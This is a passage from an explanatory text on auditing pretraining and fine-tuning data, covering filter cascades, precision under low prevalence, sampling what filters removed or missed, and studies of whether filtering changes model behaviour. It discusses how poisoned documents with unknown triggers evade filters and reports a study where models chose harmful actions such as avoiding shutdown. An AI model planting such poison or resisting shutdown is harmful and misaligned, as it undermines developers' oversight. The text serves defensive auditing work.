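### Cheap checks first, expensive checks last

In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) timed two classifiers on one gigabyte of web text. FastText, a very small classifier, took 42 seconds, while DistilBERT, a larger neural network, took six and a half hours. At those speeds, FastText would take ten days to process 20 terabytes, roughly the size of OLMo's pretraining corpus, and DistilBERT would take 15 years. Better hardware shortens both times, but running the best available model on every page is still impractical.

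A filter cascade gets around this by running cheap checks on everything and expensive checks only on what the cheap ones flag. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. A full cascade of this kind has three stages:

1. A blocklist checks every document. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on dangerous biology and then confirm that each term was relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and any document with at least two of them went to the next stage.
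2. A small classifier reads what the blocklist flagged. Theirs learned from 198,184 labelled documents. It read long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.
3. A language model judge reviews what remains. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run this stage on their corpus, but they did use a language model to label about 75,000 web documents, which helped train and test the classifier.

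If their rates held for a corpus the size of OLMo's, and the classifier used a threshold of 0.5, the work would shrink quickly:

| Stage | Documents to examine | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 3,080 million | 100% |
| Small classifier | 259 million | 8.42% |
| Language model judge | 29 million | 0.94% |

The first two stages took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. Filtering, including building the classifier, used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

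A cascade's misses add up, because a document the blocklist doesn't flag never reaches the judge. The first stage should therefore flag generously. In tests, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents, though only 44–58% of what it flagged was dangerous. If two later stages each caught 95% of the dangerous documents that reached them, the whole cascade would catch 88% (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95). The test documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the blocklist might do worse on a forum post that explains a dangerous procedure in everyday words.

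Some developers filter for much less than this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

### How accuracy varies with the kind of harm

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a wider range of harms in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Their scheme has five categories of harm, and within each one a page is safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses the subject without promoting harm. For example, a history of riots is topical, but a page calling for a riot is toxic.

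The Microsoft researchers started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to narrow these to about 50,000 candidates. They then built a test set of 491 pages that covered every category and included some unrelated pages. Two experts labelled each page independently, with an agreement score of 0.77 out of 1. The table shows how well GPT-4o, given a second, more careful prompt, identified the toxic pages.

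| Category | Toxic pages in the set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 73% | 61% |
| Ideological harm, such as health disinformation | 50 | 80% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 41 | 89% | 87% |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 77% | 77% |
| Self-harm | 12 | 59% | 83% |
| Toxic in any category | – | 87% | 79% |

The filter did best on sexual content, which is relatively easy to recognise from its vocabulary. It missed about four in ten pages of hate and of disinformation, the two categories that matter most to an auditor concerned with values. Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors on hate to pages that report a hateful incident without endorsing it, like the historian's article that quotes a slur. The self-harm figures are rough because they are based on only 12 pages, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The researchers also refined the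 prompt on pages from the same collection, which may have raised all the scores somewhat.

Nobody knows how many toxic pages the first, broad prompt discarded. In an earlier check, it caught all of the roughly 200 pages tested, but the researchers had found those pages by typing the harms into search engines, and pages that are easy to find that way are probably also easy for a filter to catch.

A prompt that works with one model can fail with another. The same careful prompt had a recall of 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and 23% with Gemma 2 27B. An auditor who changes the model behind a filter therefore has to test the filter again.

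Running GPT-4o on a whole corpus is too expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled toxic. That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. If HarmFormer caught 81% of the toxic pages that GPT-4o correctly flags and none of the toxic pages that GPT-4o misses, it would find only 64% of all toxic pages.

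Fine-tuning data needs a broader set of checks because this is where wrong labels and backdoors harm the model. *Safactory* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes an audit tool with 23 checkers for 13 kinds of risk. Some checkers match patterns such as bank card numbers, some are trained classifiers, and some prompt a language model. One looks for backdoors by analysing the entire dataset at once. The tool's average recall was 80%, compared with 49% for the best alternative. Specialised safety models did very well on the risks they were built for but found almost none of the swapped preference labels.

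The test used about 100 examples per risk, and the researchers had introduced some of the faults themselves, for instance by swapping the labels in HH-RLHF. They report only recall, which would be 100% for a program that flagged every example. An auditor would need the false alarm rate before deciding whether to use the tool.

### Why most flags can be wrong

About a third of the pages in Mendu and colleagues' test were toxic, compared with a few percent of the web. This difference matters because precision depends on prevalence. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, and a filter has recall *r* and flags a share *f* of the clean documents by mistake, then

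precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a filter has 90% recall and flags 1% of clean documents. On OLMo's 3.08 billion documents, the results would be:

| Bad documents | Caught | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.6 million (2%) | 55.4 million | 30.2 million | 65% |
| 3.08 million (0.1%) | 2.8 million | 30.8 million | 8% |
| 250 | 225 | 30.8 million | 0.0007% |

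The filter performs equally well in every row. If the training data contains 250 bad documents, a person checking the documents it flags would read about 137,000 clean ones for each bad one.

More filters help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second filter with the same error rates checked the 31 million flags, and a third checked what was left. If the three filters' mistakes were unrelated, about 182 poisoned documents and 3,080 clean ones would remain, and a person could read them in 54 hours. But if one filter wrongly flags odd-looking code, the next probably will too. If the second filter cleared only half of the false flags, more than 15 million flags would remain.

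A developer could also delete all 31 million flagged documents unread. This would remove 1% of the corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Low precision may therefore be tolerable when the goal is to remove poison. It is harder to achieve 90% recall on poison that nobody has seen before, and the attacker can respond by planting 2,500 documents so that 250 get through.

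Filters can also fail when text differs from their training data. Jansen and colleagues trained DistilBERT on tweets, where it scored 91% on a combined average of precision and recall. It then labelled 78.7% of a gigabyte of web text as harmful, which the researchers considered unrealistic. They had more success with a small language model trained only on adult web pages. The filter removes documents that this model predicts well, because they resemble those pages. Depending on the threshold, it flagged 0.5% to 1% of the same gigabyte.

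### Reading what a filter removed

People can check a filter by reading a random sample of what it removed. This is quick, because even 100 documents will show whether a large share of the removals were mistakes.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported an early check of this kind on C4, a large web corpus whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. They took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

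They also checked how strongly removal was associated with 22 kinds of reference to identity. The blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. It disproportionately removed text about and by minorities, including pages that contained nothing offensive. The method suits an auditor with visual tools, because a map of the removed documents can reveal a whole subject that the filter should have kept.

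O'Brien and colleagues read some of the text their biology filter removed. It included an article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about oil prices, and a question about protecting software from being copied. They conclude that the filter's false alarm rate is probably high, but they didn't measure it on the real corpus.

Whether a filter was wrong to remove a text can depend on what the reader thinks would be lost. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators considered the harm of both keeping and removing a sentence. They marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advert for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters had let through. One annotator wanted to keep practical information about a health condition because people with the condition would miss it. An auditor who asks only whether a text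 is harmful will tend to approve removing such information.

### Estimating what a filter missed

To find the bad documents a filter missed, an auditor has to read documents it kept, which takes longer because most of them are fine. In the 2% example above, the filter keeps 2,994 million documents, of which 6.2 million are bad. An auditor who read 1,000 random ones would find two bad documents on average.

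If a sample of 1,000 contains two misses, the estimated total is about 6 million, with a 95% interval of 0.7 million to 22 million. Since the filter caught 55 million, its recall could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Reporting only the middle of that range would make the filter seem much better tested than it is.

The auditor can learn more from the same reading time by using the filter's scores to choose documents. Misses are often concentrated just below the threshold, so the auditor might read 700 documents from the highest-scoring 5% of the kept text and 300 from the rest, then weight each group's result by the group's size. The sample from the rest is still necessary because a filter can give a very low score to a kind of harm it wasn't trained on. Mixing removed and kept documents and hiding the filter's decisions also helps keep those decisions from influencing the readers.

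Planted texts can test a filter as well as a search. If the filter removes 45 of 50 known bad documents, its recall on documents like those is probably between 79% and 96%. The planted documents should vary in form. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Such rewrites would also make good test cases. HalfLife, a method from Graf and colleagues, extends this test to crawling and text extraction.

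Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes filtering repeatedly, each time with a model trained on the cleaner corpus, and then having people sample the final corpus. If each round removes a share *q* of the remaining harmful text, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is left after *n* rounds. With *q* at 80%, two rounds would leave 4%. The paper reports no experiments, and *q* may well fall after the first round because the remaining text is the hardest for the filter to detect. Young acknowledges this and suggests that two rounds might instead remove 80% and then half of the rest, which would leave 10%.

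Young also argues that sampling would give a statistical guarantee about the whole corpus. As with any random sample, that guarantee would be weak for rare faults. The sample also would not reveal harm that comes from a combination of texts. Young's example is a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that are each acceptable but together help someone make something dangerous.

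### Does filtering change what the model does?

As with removing attributed examples, the only direct test of a filter is to train models with and without the text it removes. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed text with other text so that every model trained for equally long. They then tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

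| | No filter | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in questions, choosing from four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Stand-in questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average on general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first two rows, so the filtered models did no better than guessing on one version of the test and somewhat better on the other. The general scores barely changed, even though the blocklist alone removed more than 8% of the documents.

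The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering helps less when a model can search the web. Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as model size increased.

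Filtering works less well against attitudes than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic text, and found that the models were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular documents. A model may also need to have seen toxic text to recognise and avoid it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from several studies that filtering out an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but filtering out toxic text does not.

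In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI teach a model to misbehave. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model answered 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a responsible action and a tempting but harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers based some questions on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote the extra training documents only for the article questions.

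| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and the improvement carried over to questions with no matching documents. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one.

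A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% doesn't show that ordinary web text makes a model strongly inclined to misbehave. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

Both approaches had drawbacks. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including much harmless writing about AI. The average score on seven ability tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 48% for the one trained on filtered data and 45% for the one given good examples throughout its training. Adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining reduced the drop in the average score to about two points and kept most of the benefit.

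*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, models trained without any quality filter did best. The study measured how well models learn, not the values they express, and it found little text in Common Crawl that was false but looked reliable. The result is a good reason not to delete poor writing automatically, but it doesn't weaken the case for removing instructions for making weapons.

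Even a model pretrained on clean data can produce unsafe output. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained image generators after removing every picture their safety filters flagged as unsafe. The models still produced some unsafe images, apparently by combining safe elements, and later fine-tuning on only safe images made the problem worse. If language models behave similarly, auditors need to test the finished model as well as the filter.

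### Dividing the work

The table assigns each fault to a person or a program, whichever is more likely to find it. "Both" means that a program narrows the search and a person judges the results.

| Fault | Reader, filter or both | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known illegal images | Filter | Hashes find copies without anyone viewing the collection |
| Personal data with a fixed format | Filter, with samples for a reader | Patterns find card numbers quickly but also match other numbers |
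| Junk that makes up much of a source | Reader first, then filter | A few pages reveal it, and a program can remove the rest |
| Openly hateful or dangerous pages | Both | Filters confuse reporting with endorsement |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Both | Experts define the subject, and a cascade can remove most of it |
| Scattered wrong labels | Both | A program ranks the suspects, but some are honest disagreements |
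| Labels that annotators consistently get wrong | Reader | A classifier trained on the labels learns the mistake |
| Unwelcome preferences spread over many pairs | Both | Only counting reveals them, and only people can say they are unwelcome |
| Poison with known wording or a known source | Filter | A search or a provenance record retrieves it |
| Fluent poison with an unknown trigger | Neither reliably | Readers overlook it, and false flags bury it |
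| Traits hidden in unrelated text | Neither by reading the text | Detection requires measuring what a model would learn |
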